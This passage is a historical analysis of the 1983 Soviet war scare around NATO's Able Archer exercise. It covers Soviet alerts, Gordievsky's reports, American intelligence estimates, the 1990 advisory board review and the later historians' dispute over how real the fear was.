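British and American intelligence also reported that Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons to the units that would deliver them and suspended all flights except intelligence flights. The movement of warheads is the more worrying sign, because the grounding of aircraft may have been routine. Grounding keeps as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, but air forces also fly less over a holiday, and 7 November was the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Tkachenko, a missile officer, recalled in 2007 that crews in their bunkers were told an attack was more likely because of the holiday, not because of Able Archer. If the holiday raised readiness every year, part of the alert was unrelated to NATO, but the holiday does not explain why American analysts thought the air force's posture abnormal.

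The main witness for the missile forces is Colonel General Viktor Yesin, who dealt with SS-20 missiles at the headquarters of the Strategic Rocket Forces. He said in an interview that his and other nuclear forces went on "combat alert" but never came close to launching. Headquarters received news of the exercise every six or eight hours, and the head of the Rocket Forces, Marshal Vladimir Tolubko, followed it constantly. Yesin was also confident that Ogarkov was in the armed forces' protected command post at the climax, though he seems to have inferred this rather than remembered seeing him there.

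Both camps of historians quote the interview with Yesin. Miles quotes him as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and was not planning a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive prints the rest of the sentence, in which Yesin says they "couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of one. His full account describes a precaution against a strike the commanders thought unlikely. Yesin had served in Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis and thought 1983 less tense. Batenin could not remember a tenser time since 1962, but he too said that he had not feared an imminent war.

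The alert did not extend to all Soviet forces. Sergei Akhromeyev, then first deputy chief of the General Staff, denied that there had been a general alert. In 1990 he told an American journalist that he did not remember Able Archer, but had considered Autumn Forge and Reforger the most dangerous NATO exercises. Soviet officers generally knew the whole series as Autumn Forge, so a witness who does not recognise the name "Able Archer" may still remember the events.

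According to Miles, the alert ended on 9 November, the day the scenario reached nuclear use. He argues that commanders who feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed when it was most likely to come. This is a strong point if the date is right, but the date depends mainly on Yesin's memory and Barrass's research. The American message of December 1983, as Perroots cited it in the State Department volume, links the 4th Air Army's heightened readiness to 2–11 November. Those are also the British dates for the exercise, so they may not show when the alert ended. The missile forces may also have stood down before the aircraft did.

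### Perroots's decision

According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), American commanders would ordinarily have answered a Soviet alert like this one with similar steps, to show that they were watching and ready. Perroots told his superior, the commander of the US Air Forces in Europe, what the Soviet aircraft were doing, and advised waiting to see what happened next rather than raising American readiness. The commander agreed, and the two sides did not begin raising their alerts in response to each other.

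Perroots learned of the alert in Poland only after he had made his recommendation, so he was responding to a situation that seemed less serious than the one he described in 1989. Had he known of the alert, he might have found it harder to recommend doing nothing. Nobody had told officers in his position that the Soviets might be afraid of an American attack. The advisory board later praised him but concluded that he had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance". *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) uses that phrase in its headline.

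There was a reasonable worst-case argument for the usual response, an American alert. If the Soviet aircraft had been preparing to attack, American aircraft left at normal readiness would have been easy targets on the ground. But Soviet intelligence was already listening to NATO forces simulate the stages of an alert, and the Centre expected an attack to come under cover of an exercise. A real American alert during the exercise would have matched that expectation. The Soviets could then have armed more aircraft, American intelligence would have detected this, and the Americans would have had a stronger reason to go further. How far such a spiral would have gone is guesswork, and Soviet commanders might well have recognised the American alert as a response to their own.

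### What Soviet officers wrote afterwards

On 19 November, eight days after the exercise ended, Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment of armed forces for aggression". He named Autumn Forge, which he said had covered the Atlantic and Western Europe from Norway to Turkey. The National Security Archive calls this a public admission of alarm by a member of the Politburo.

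Ustinov's *Pravda* article is certainly a document from the time, and he was in a position to know what the armed forces had reported. But the Soviet government also used *Pravda* to address the West, and the West German parliament was to vote on the new missiles three days later. Ustinov was also arguing for better equipment and higher readiness in the armed forces. He complained of the "ever-growing scope" of the exercises, although Hoffmann had told Honecker in September that the number of people taking part had fallen from 410,000 to 250,000. He was writing about manoeuvres in which hundreds of thousands of people took part and troops really did deploy, so his words fit Autumn Forge as a whole better than Able Archer's five days of messages, and he did not claim that anyone had mistaken an exercise for an attack.

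In February 1984, Colonel L. V. Levadov reviewed NATO's 1983 training in the General Staff's confidential journal, *Voennaya mysl'* (Military Thought). He opened with Ustinov's warning and discussed Autumn Forge and Able Archer by name. He wrote that the exercises had come so close to real combat conditions that it was difficult to tell training from preparations for large-scale aggression. Since he was writing for Soviet officers, he had less reason than Ustinov to exaggerate for foreign readers, though he was unlikely to contradict his minister.

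However, Levadov attributed the difficulty to "Western military observers". The Archive suggested in 2018 that he did this to criticise the Soviet military without appearing to, and it left the phrase out when it quoted the sentence again in 2025. The suggestion is plausible, but taken literally, the sentence describes what Western observers thought. Levadov was more concrete about nuclear use, writing that NATO had rehearsed "limited" nuclear war more often in 1983 and had in some cases practised conventional attacks following a massive nuclear strike.

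General Valentin Varennikov, who served on the General Staff, wrote in his memoirs that the Zapad (West) 83 exercise had prepared Soviet forces, for the first time since the Second World War, to strike first if they had reliable information that the enemy's leaders had decided on a surprise attack. He mentions artillery and aircraft but does not say whether the strike was nuclear. In 1981, Andropov had given the KGB the job of supplying such information.

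## 1984–1991: what Western governments concluded and changed

Hardly anyone in the White House knew in November 1983 that Soviet aircraft in Poland and East Germany had gone on alert. American intelligence did not learn the extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise, and no President's Daily Brief of the period mentioned it. These details come from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review that the National Security Archive (2015) published after a 12-year fight for its release. The warning that Moscow might really be frightened came mainly from the British, who had an agent inside the KGB's London residency.

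### Gordievsky and the British warning

Oleg Gordievsky joined the KGB in the early 1960s and served twice in Copenhagen. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 turned him against the government he worked for, and in 1974 he began passing secrets to MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. The KGB sent him to London in 1982, where he rose to deputy head of the residency and, by early 1985, acting head. He could show the British what KGB headquarters was asking for and tell them how his colleagues responded. But he had no direct access to the Politburo, and learned of the leaders' fears through KGB instructions and conversations with KGB and GRU officers.

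The London examples in the board's report probably come from him. In March 1984 the head of the residency had an officer forward a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The residency had taken the story from a British newspaper, but sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format London had not used for over three years. The same month, a junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. The Centre praised London for news of a local blood donor campaign. Most of the London officers had grown sceptical of RYAN and often missed the fortnightly deadline, so Moscow kept reminding them.

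MI6 shared his reports with the CIA without naming him. McFarlane recalled discussing them with Reagan several times in 1983 and early 1984, according to a 1988 memorandum in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the war scare. A fuller British assessment followed in March 1984, and the British ambassador raised it with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official. The department's intelligence bureau believed the Soviets were running a huge propaganda campaign. The officer who briefed Eagleburger told the board he had meant his version to "discourage the British". The ambassador was not entirely clear about the events, and his best-informed aide was out of the country. Some Americans suspected the Foreign Office of using the story to make Reagan soften his language and delay the new missiles. Officials in the British Ministry of Defence also had doubts.

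The KGB came to suspect Gordievsky, recalled him to Moscow in 1985 and interrogated him. MI6 smuggled him out that July. According to a CIA history that Jones quotes, the British then debriefed him 150 times, took 6,000 pages of notes and found no significant inaccuracies. Historians have since questioned parts of his story. Even a perfectly accurate witness in London could have shown only that the Centre was demanding signs of an attack, not that the Politburo expected one. Only a few American readers got a full account, in October 1985. According to a *Washington Post* story of August 1986, many senior officials with long experience of East-West relations had still not heard of it.

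### The estimate of May 1984

Six months after Able Archer, the American intelligence agencies gave their first joint verdict in *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (Director of Central Intelligence, 1984). This was a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a shorter version of the usual estimate written to answer a pressing question. In his cover note to a Pentagon official, *SNIE (SANITIZED)* (Meyer, 1984), Herbert Meyer of the National Intelligence Council called it the agencies' "first Community product" on the recent flurry of Soviet activity.

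The American intelligence estimate "Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities", of May 1984, tried to explain a run of odd events since the previous November. The Soviet navy had held a very large exercise in the Norwegian Sea and sent out unusual numbers of missile submarines. Moscow had tried to change the rules of the air corridors to Berlin, gathered aircraft near Afghanistan and filled its newspapers with talk of war. The estimate considered whether American exercises had alarmed the Soviets, whether Moscow was hiding preparations for its own attack, and whether a weak general secretary had lost control of the military. It rejected all three in favour of ordinary explanations for each event, and held "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States".

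They had several reasons. The Soviet armed forces as a whole had not gone to combat readiness, and Soviet diplomatic messages were uncompromising but did not sound afraid. Moscow had also shown restraint, for example by not responding with force when a Soviet tanker hit a mine off Nicaragua in March. Soviet exercises took months or years to plan, so most of them could hardly have been reactions to a recent fright. Only selected air units had raised their readiness during Able Archer, and the drafters concluded that Moscow had "clearly revealed" that it did not expect a NATO attack.

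The point about exercises is good, but the inference from Able Archer is poor. A government that feared both an attack and provoking one would raise readiness in a few units and do so quietly, and some intelligence officials later told the board that this may be what happened. American intelligence had not seen the whole Soviet force go on alert since the Second World War, so nobody knew how frightened the leaders would have to be to order that. The analysts also seem to have assumed that any unit they had no information about was at normal readiness. The KGB had tended to make the opposite mistake, recording the signs of an attack that it saw and ignoring the absence of others.

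The estimate called it "conceivable" that the Soviet talk reflected a real worry about an early attack, and "quite possible" that official propaganda had made the military and the security services anxious. It attributed the KGB's orders to look for an attack to this anxiety, but the timing fits badly, since the residencies received their first RYAN requirements in November 1981, two years before the propaganda reached its height. The estimate also acknowledged inadequate information about what Soviet leaders were thinking, how politics in Moscow affected military operations, and how the Soviets interpreted American exercises and reconnaissance. These gaps make it hard to justify a strong belief that the leaders saw no danger. The judgement is much easier to defend because it referred only to "imminent" danger, and leaders who expected a war within weeks would probably have done much more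 than the Soviets did.

### How to tell fear from a display of it

In June 1984 William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent Reagan a different assessment. It came from the National Warning Staff, a small office that watched for signs of approaching war, and the intelligence agencies had not agreed on it. The staff thought the Soviets had concluded that war was becoming more likely and were preparing for it at a deliberate pace. Casey argued that the Soviets were doing more than making speeches. They were accepting consumer discontent and unhappy troops for the sake of readiness, which suggested that they meant what they said. In March 1984, for example, the Politburo had decided not to lend army trucks and soldiers for the harvest, for the first time since 1968, the year of the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and factories had switched from making tractors to making tanks.

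Reagan found the list "really scary", according to McFarlane, who was less convinced. McFarlane knew the idea of an American first strike was preposterous, and he asked why Moscow had not raised the fear through diplomats if it was real. Andropov had in fact warned Harriman about war by miscalculation a year earlier, though he had not said he expected a deliberate attack. In August the agencies issued a second estimate that repeated the May conclusion almost word for word.

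Casey was looking for evidence in the right place. A government will denounce the enemy, warn visitors and hold impressive exercises whether it is frightened or only pretending to be in order to stop new missiles. These signals have a likelihood ratio close to one, so collecting more of them does not settle which explanation is right. Signs that are expensive, or that the other side was never supposed to see, are more informative. The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each sign would be under three explanations.

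| Sign | Propaganda only | Fear of falling behind | Fear of an early attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public accusations, warnings to visitors | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Secret KGB orders to look for attack preparations | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Tractor plants turned over to tanks | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| Quiet alert of some air units during an exercise | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
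| No alert of the whole force | Likely | Likely | Possible, if leaders feared provoking an attack |

Some Americans tried to defend the propaganda theory by suggesting that Moscow had meant the West to find the secret orders. The agencies rejected this in a July 1985 estimate on Soviet deception, because the Soviets could not have controlled the timing or content of such a leak. The KGB would also have needed to know that Gordievsky was a British agent and leave him in place to read its cables.

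The Soviet measures that took real resources are also hard to explain as propaganda, but they fit a long arms race at least as well as a sudden attack. The unpublicised air alert is the best evidence that the Soviets feared an attack, and it lasted about a week. Reagan was still undecided in March 1984. Index cards for his meeting with Ambassador Hartman asked whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or whether it was all "huffing and puffing". No record of Hartman's answer has turned up. Jones thinks the right answer was both. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis at the time, came to think that the Soviets had not been "crying wolf", even if they did not believe an attack was imminent. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the CIA's first analysis of the episode, still believed that they had only been "rattling their pots and pans".

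### Perroots's protest

The agencies changed their minds slowly and mostly in private. In a 1988 estimate of Soviet intelligence capabilities, they accepted that RYAN had come from high-level political concern, but only in an annex that very few people could read. That December, a much more widely circulated estimate of Soviet nuclear forces still repeated the old doubts.

In January 1989 Leonard Perroots, who was retiring as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, sent his account of the November 1983 alert to the director of central intelligence and the board, among others. He complained mainly about the warning system. For about a week no American warning indicator had registered the grounding of Soviet aircraft, because two days without flying were followed by a weekend and then the November holiday. The more alarming report about Poland did not reach his analysts in time because its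 source was too secret. He wrote that he had spent the next six months "on a soapbox" about Able Archer and had suggested moving the exercise to another time of year so that the holiday could not hide a real stand-down.

The National Intelligence Council answered in March 1989. Its chairman thought the failing of 1984 "was not grave". The commentary attached to his note treated the 1984 and 1988 judgements as broadly the same, although the agencies had dismissed the Soviet fear in 1984 and accepted it in 1988. The commentary also credited the 1984 drafters with noticing the effect of three general secretaries' deaths, but the third, Konstantin Chernenko, died seven months after the later of the two 1984 estimates. The commentary conceded, however, that fear of a sudden Western attack had compelled the Soviets to consider striking first at any sign of preparations.

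### The report of 1990

The board spent a year reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials. It concluded that the war scare was real, "at least in the minds of some Soviet leaders", and that in 1983 Washington may have put its relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger" without meaning to. It called its account plausible but not final, and admitted that it was hard to gauge how much Able Archer had worried the Soviets.

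Much of the board's new evidence concerned reaction times. In 1980 Soviet missile submarines on duty had to be able to fire within four hours of an order, and by some point between 1982 and 1985 they could do it in 20 minutes. Tactical missile brigades that had once needed a day or more to reach full readiness now had eight hours to do so. In August 1981 Brezhnev had Warsaw Pact leaders sign a secret document that let Moscow take the alliance to war without consulting them. In 1984 Soviet strategic forces for the first time built their training around surviving and answering a surprise attack. The board also heard that Akhromeyev had called war "imminent" later that year, though the source is redacted, and that the Politburo had forbidden senior military and KGB leaders to be away from their offices for long.

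The board treated these events as a pattern, whereas the 1984 estimate had explained them one at a time. Finding a separate innocent reason for each event can hide how unlikely it is that so many would happen together. But looking for a pattern can also mislead, because a single cause, such as a long programme to make Soviet forces quicker and harder to destroy, could have produced most of the signs on the board's list. Those signs should then count as one, as with the KGB's own indicators. The board's case is therefore probably stronger for a lasting fear of surprise attack than for a moment of panic in November 1983. The board itself reported that the fear faded from late 1984. When the acting head of the London residency, presumably Gordievsky, raised RYAN with a senior colleague in Moscow in January 1985, he received "a strong Russian expletive" in reply.

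### The KGB's computer score

The board described a computer program that measured Soviet power against American. The KGB began work on it in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted pieces of data, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees updated it, the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet economy, and the Politburo received monthly reports. The board and its sources used the name VRYAN for both this program and the search for indicators, which can make the search sound more computerised than it was.

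The program gave the United States a fixed value of 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. Below the critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military would have to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score was 45. If the score worked as a simple ratio, it would have reached 40 once American power grew by another 12.5 per cent while Soviet power stood still (45/40 = 1.125). The Soviet score could therefore fall simply because the United States grew richer and bought more weapons.

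The weak premise was that an American government with decisive superiority would be inclined to attack. This turned a measure of capability into a forecast of intent. The United States had something close to that superiority in the 1950s and did not attack. The program also fits a fear of falling behind better than a fear of imminent attack, since a score that moves a few points a year is little help in predicting an attack in any particular month. Fischer writes that the KGB had already used the program to prepare an estimate in early 1981, which found that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War.

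A partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. The board did not find that this was Soviet policy. It knew of no link between the program and any military plan, and no evidence that the Politburo had prepared for the threshold. It could not say how much the score influenced the leaders, but suspected that they took the figures seriously because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. In American simulations that approximated the program, a surprise attack left the Soviet Union able to deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that its war plans required, which suggested another reason for anxiety.

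### Probability and the cost of being wrong

The board criticised the method of the 1984 estimates more than their conclusion. It accepted that a reasonable analyst in 1984 might have thought propaganda, or a power struggle in the Kremlin, more likely than real fear. But it wanted analysts to set out each explanation, give it a rough probability, and judge how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Taking a Soviet pretence seriously would do little harm, but if the fear was real and Washington ignored it, the United States might hold provocative exercises and set off the Soviet warning system.

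A precaution is worth taking when *qL* > *c*, or *q* > *c*/*L*, where *q* is the probability that the Soviet fear is real, *c* is the loss from taking the precaution, and *L* is the loss it would prevent if the fear is real. Suppose that giving notice of an exercise causes a loss of one unit and would prevent an expected loss of 50 if the fear is real. Notice is then worth giving if *q* is above 2 per cent, so an analyst who was 90 per cent sure that the Soviets were bluffing should still have recommended it. If cancelling the Pershing II deployment caused half as much loss as it would prevent, *q* would have to exceed 50 per cent.

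In 1984 American officials were mostly arguing about the second kind of precaution, stopping the missiles, because Moscow was asking for it. The government could have doubted the Soviet fear, kept the missiles and still changed its exercises, but the argument over missiles tempted officials to insist that the fear was false. The method resembles the worst-case assessment behind RYAN because it gives weight to an unlikely danger, but it is safer because the recommended response is restraint. A Soviet general who applied the same method to a pre-emptive strike would have to weigh the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

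### Did the scare change Reagan's mind?

On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans ought to tell them, without going soft, that nobody intended to attack them. The same day, his defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs briefed him on American plans for nuclear war, which he found sobering. In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, he made reducing the risk of war his first priority and called for a constructive dialogue with Moscow. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and finding that they had much in common.

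The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union really did change, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. She argued that Able Archer helped to cause the change, along with the war-plan briefing and *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Reagan's memoirs give her some support. He wrote that he was surprised to learn in his first three years in office that many people at the top of the Soviet system were genuinely afraid of America.

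McFarlane disagreed. In the 1988 memorandum he said that Reagan had always intended to rebuild American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second, so the January speech was part of a long-planned shift. By his account, Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways that need not concern the Americans or faking fear to sway them, and neither Gordievsky's reports nor the Soviet campaign had changed the policy. Other evidence supports his account, since Reagan had received Dobrynin at the White House in February 1983 and written to Andropov by hand in July. But the speech came in an election year, a year before the second term began. McFarlane's memory was also imperfect. He told the board that he could not remember hearing anything about Able Archer, but told an interviewer in 1989 which leaders had stayed out of it.

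American intelligence did not report the alert in Poland until December, so news of it cannot have prompted Reagan's diary entry, although Gordievsky's earlier reports may have. The staff behind Reagan's speech did not believe that war had been close. Jack Matlock, his Soviet specialist, wrote in January 1984 that Soviet leaders were "not overly nervous" about an immediate clash but very nervous about the military balance in five to ten years. Most likely, Reagan was already moving towards talks, and the evidence of Soviet fear made him keener to reassure Moscow and perhaps quicker to say so.

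### Notice of exercises and launches

Three agreements of the next few years dealt directly with the danger that one side would misread the other's preparations. The first came out of a conference of 35 European and North American states that opened in Stockholm on 17 January 1984, the day after Reagan's speech. The states had agreed in September 1983 to hold the conference, so Able Archer cannot have been the reason for it. Under rules from 1975, states were asked to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm document of September 1986 required 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and an invitation to observers if there were 17,000 troops or more. Each state also had to publish a calendar of the coming year's exercises. A state that suspected a breach could demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse,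 and its inspectors could arrive within 36 hours.

These rules made it much harder to use an exercise as cover for an invasion. An attacker would have to announce manoeuvres six weeks ahead and let enemy officers observe them, or break the rules and so alert the other side. The rules would have covered Reforger, but they applied only to troops in the field. Able Archer involved hardly any, so NATO could have held the same exercise in 1987 without telling anyone. Papers released in 2013 show that Thatcher had already asked how to remove the danger of a Soviet overreaction, and that her officials had suggested routinely informing Moscow of NATO exercises with a nuclear element.

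In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow, joined by a direct satellite link. The American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted the idea since the early 1980s. The centres opened in 1988 and carried routine notices, leaving emergencies to the existing hotline between the leaders. In May 1988 the two governments agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. A duty officer who saw a test on his screen could now check it against a list. The agreement would not have helped Petrov in 1983, because his computers reported missiles that did not exist. The treaty of December 1987 that abolished the Pershing II gave Soviet planners the most direct relief.

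The notification agreements covered field exercises and missile launches, and left the intelligence agencies' habits largely unchanged. In 1990 the board found that American double agents had sometimes given the Soviets military material that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive attack. It also found that the FBI had noticed Czechoslovak spies looking for signs of war in 1983 and 1984, but that the analysts never received this information. The board asked the National Security Council to oversee a new study of how Soviet leaders made decisions, and recommended that the United States review how it ran its exercises.

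## 1988–2026: the dispute over how real the fear was

The public could not read the advisory board's report until 2015, 25 years after the board finished it. Until then, almost everything written about a Soviet panic in November 1983 came originally from Oleg Gordievsky.

### Gordievsky and the missing telegram

Gordievsky's story first appeared in 1988, in the last chapter of *The Storm Birds*, a book about Soviet defectors by the journalist Gordon Brook-Shepherd. Brook-Shepherd wrote that the Kremlin had "pressed what came close to a panic button" over Able Archer, but gave no sources. Gordievsky supplied the details in 1990, in a history of the KGB that he wrote with Christopher Andrew. He said the Centre sent its residencies a flash telegram on 8 or 9 November (he could not recall which) reporting an alert at American bases. He concluded that Moscow feared the countdown to a first strike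 might have begun under cover of the exercise. He told the story again in 1991 and in his 1995 memoirs, and Miles regards all four accounts as versions of one man's recollection.

Nobody has found the telegram, and Miles points out that none of the KGB instructions Gordievsky published in 1991 connects RYAN with Able Archer. The nearest thing to such a link is a telegram of 5 November, in which the Centre told the London residency that only seven to ten days might pass between a preliminary decision to attack and the order to do so. This was two days before NATO staff began rehearsing nuclear release, and the Centre was evidently thinking about the timing of a surprise attack. But it was answering a question from London, and the lines that historians usually quote do not mention the exercise.

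Soviet witnesses have disputed Gordievsky's account. Viktor Cherkashin, who was in the KGB's Washington residency at the time, did not remember the telegram Gordievsky described. Sergei Akhromeyev, the General Staff officer who denied that there had been a general alert, called Gordievsky's revelations "self-serving falsifications" and said the General Staff would hardly have briefed a KGB officer on its secrets. That is probably true, but Gordievsky claimed to have read a KGB telegram, not to have known what the General Staff was doing.

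The historian Mark Kramer, whose work Miles summarises, offers a kinder explanation. He suggests that KGB informants reported unfounded rumours about the exercise, and Gordievsky mistook their reports for a statement of what Moscow believed. Informants had plenty to report. American bases tightened their security after a bomb killed American marines in Beirut on 23 October. The invasion of Grenada two days later set off a burst of coded messages between Washington and London, because the island had been a British colony. The Centre regarded both as possible signs of an attack.

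So a telegram of roughly this kind may well have existed. Gordievsky has proved right about RYAN and about Andropov's order, which makes the rest of his account more credible, though he was remembering this message years later and did not have a copy. Even a genuine telegram would only show that KGB headquarters was alarmed or wanted its officers to check an alarming report. Gordievsky's later remarks are milder than the story that grew out of his account. In Ben Macintyre's 2018 biography, Gordievsky treats the exercise as a sign of mounting paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

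The best check would be a British record, since Gordievsky presumably told MI6 what he had seen. In Unredacted in 2017, Jones and Barrass argued about a British intelligence report that is still secret. Jones quoted a defence ministry paper of May 1984 that mentions "an unprecedented Soviet reaction to Able Archer 83" and reports of "alleged concern" about a NATO attack. He suspected that the full report would make the danger look greater. Barrass, who studied the subject as a member of the committee that produced the report, said it would add nothing to Jones's case. Barrass is better placed to know, but outsiders cannot check what he says.

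### What each release added

Benjamin Fischer's 1997 study for the CIA relied on Gordievsky's published accounts. Fischer acknowledged that senior Soviet officials said they had known nothing of the exercise, that otherwise candid memoirs did not mention it, and that no document supported Gordievsky's specific claims about it. He later argued that American operations had frightened Moscow more than the 1984 estimate stated, but that the exercise had not come close to causing a nuclear war.

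The Stasi papers gave historians their first large body of evidence on RYAN that did not come from Gordievsky. In January 2014, Unredacted (2014) still called the KGB directive of February 1983, which Gordievsky had supplied, the most comprehensive account of the operation. That November, Schaefer and colleagues published 233 pages of translated East German documents. The historian Vojtech Mastny has pointed out that Stasi officers shredded many papers in late 1989 but kept those that showed their professional skill or portrayed them as peacemakers. The surviving papers may therefore make East German intelligence look calmer and shrewder than it was, which would favour the sceptics. The East German army's reports and the Czechoslovak ones, on which Miles also relies, are less open to this objection.

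When the advisory board's report came out in 2015, the National Security Archive wrote on History News Network that it "reveals that the 1983 War Scare was real". The Archive called the report the strongest evidence to date because only the board had seen all the American intelligence. Miles objects that the board's sources were excellent evidence of what Americans believed about Soviet leaders but could not settle what those leaders thought. He makes the same objection to Jones's 2016 collection of documents, all but one of which are Western.

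The Ukrainian KGB papers of 2018 partly answered that complaint. They confirmed Andropov's order of 1981 and showed Viktor Chebrikov repeating it to KGB staff when he headed the service. But they came from a republic's archive and include nothing on how KGB headquarters in Moscow interpreted Able Archer. Three popular books published the same year again claimed that the world had come close to war. Miles found no new Soviet evidence for this in any of them. He also noted that many of the interviews for Taylor Downing's *1983*, one of the three, contradicted its thesis.

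Miles's article appeared in 2020, and the State Department's documents on Perroots followed in February 2021. Fred Kaplan concluded in Slate that the two countries had come closer to nuclear war than historians had known. Miles replied in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021) that Perroots's analysts had described Soviet aircraft on alert with an electronic jamming pod mounted, and that some readers had misread this as aircraft loaded for nuclear war. He also argued that Perroots grew alarmed years later because he had learned of Gordievsky's reports, not because of any new information about Soviet forces. That is at most half right, since Perroots had also found out, after giving his advice, about the more serious alert in Poland.

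In November 2025, the National Security Archive reposted the pages that the State Department had deleted and added a previously unpublished CIA study of how Warsaw Pact officers expected a nuclear war to begin. The Archive presents the collection as evidence that Soviet military leaders were genuinely afraid, but the CIA analysts could not tell how much of the war scare was genuine fear and how much Soviet security officials had promoted for their own purposes.

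### One note, two readings

The two camps also disagree about a document that both have read. In early October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, held talks in East Berlin with Markus Wolf. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983) is a translation of the Stasi's note, which bears the date 4 October. (The National Security Archive puts the meeting on 10 October, which cannot be right for a note written six days earlier.)

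The National Security Archive emphasises Kryuchkov's statement that his service had given "a few assignments to some KGB resident agents abroad", who had to report every two weeks. The Centre had demanded fortnightly reports in February, so this supports Gordievsky's copy of the directive. Miles instead emphasises the statement that the central and fundamental decisions "have yet to be taken". He concludes that RYAN was still a research project a month before Able Archer and that Soviet leaders could not have learned from it that an attack was coming.

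The two sentences in the note are compatible, because some officers were already sending reports while the KGB had not decided how to judge them. Kryuchkov spoke of "working out a system" to deny the enemy surprise, which suggests the system was unfinished. Ten months later Wolf recorded the KGB's explanation of a *new* system for early detection, so Miles is right that the system for evaluating the reports was not in place in November 1983.

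Miles overstates how purely scientific the work was. Kryuchkov said that it was going on at the KGB's research institute "and in the Information Department", which later housed the RYAN division. Miles quotes the whole phrase in his 2020 article, but in his 2021 reply he gives only the institute and contrasts it with the KGB's operational directorates. Jones's side overstates the operation's scale. Jones has called it the largest peacetime intelligence operation in history, but "a few assignments to some" officers suggests something much smaller.

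The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Notes on Statements made by Comrade Colonel General Kryuchkov, V. A* (1983) is a companion record of Kryuchkov's remarks, covering 3 October. Miles cites Kryuchkov's judgement there that the arms race had begun under Carter but that the Reagan administration aimed at "strategic superiority". He presents this as an early assessment of Reagan, although Reagan had been president for more than two and a half years. The later date makes the remark more useful to Miles, because the head of Soviet foreign espionage was describing a rival trying to get ahead a month before Able Archer, in a confidential talk with an ally. Wolf's office forwarded the notes to another Stasi department on 7 November, the day the nuclear part of the exercise began, simply "for your information".

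### The case for a dangerous scare

Jones, the National Security Archive and the writers who agree with them rely on four premises. The main reply follows each.

1. Soviet leaders ordered a search for a Western attack and kept it going. In September 1984 Chebrikov was still telling his staff that the most important thing was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike". Miles replies that guarding against surprise was central to Soviet doctrine throughout the Cold War and that such phrases were fairly common boilerplate. This may be true of the words, but it does not explain why the KGB also created a new division and a round-the-clock watch.

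2. Well-placed officials feared war. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's defence industry department, remembered the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" in which staff worked night shifts so that someone was always on duty. Sergei Tarasenko, a senior diplomat, said that Georgii Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, had shown him a KGB paper reporting that the United States had prepared for a first strike and might attack Soviet command centres. Akhromeyev felt no immediate threat, but said that he and many people he knew had thought the United States might start a war. Miles replies that Soviet leaders manufactured much of the mood to turn opinion against the new missiles, and he quotes the Kremlin aide Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov: "we scared our own people." That explains the public's fear much better than it explains a KGB paper passing between diplomats. But none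 of the three witnesses ties his fear to the exercise.

3. Soviet air forces prepared to use nuclear weapons while the exercise was running. Miles replies that each side routinely answered the other's big exercises with measures of its own, partly to show that it was ready. Routine explains some of this alert, but a display of readiness only works if the other side sees it, and the Americans learned the extent of this one two weeks later.

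4. Soviet doctrine favoured striking first once an attack looked imminent. The CIA study published in 2025 describes "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale", and Viktor Surikov, who had built and tested Soviet missiles for 30 years, told an American interviewer much the same. Against this, the General Staff analyst Vitalii Tsygichko described a plan, updated every six months, to fire the silo-based missiles while an American attack was under way. The plan aimed them at airfields, ports, command posts and the economy, because its authors assumed that the American silos would already be empty. That is a plan for answering an attack. The Soviet military could have had plans of both kinds, and Miles adds that a pre-emptive strike would have required the Politburo.

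In a 2017 article with J. Peter Scoblic, Jones concluded that "the Soviets mistook a NATO war game for the prelude to an actual attack". The premises do not support so strong a claim. They give decent support to the National Security Archive's statement a year later that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch, but that the confrontation and the new missiles had raised the risk of war by miscalculation.

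### The case against

Miles, Kramer, Mastny and Barrass think that Soviet leaders knew Able Archer was an exercise. Their case has six premises.

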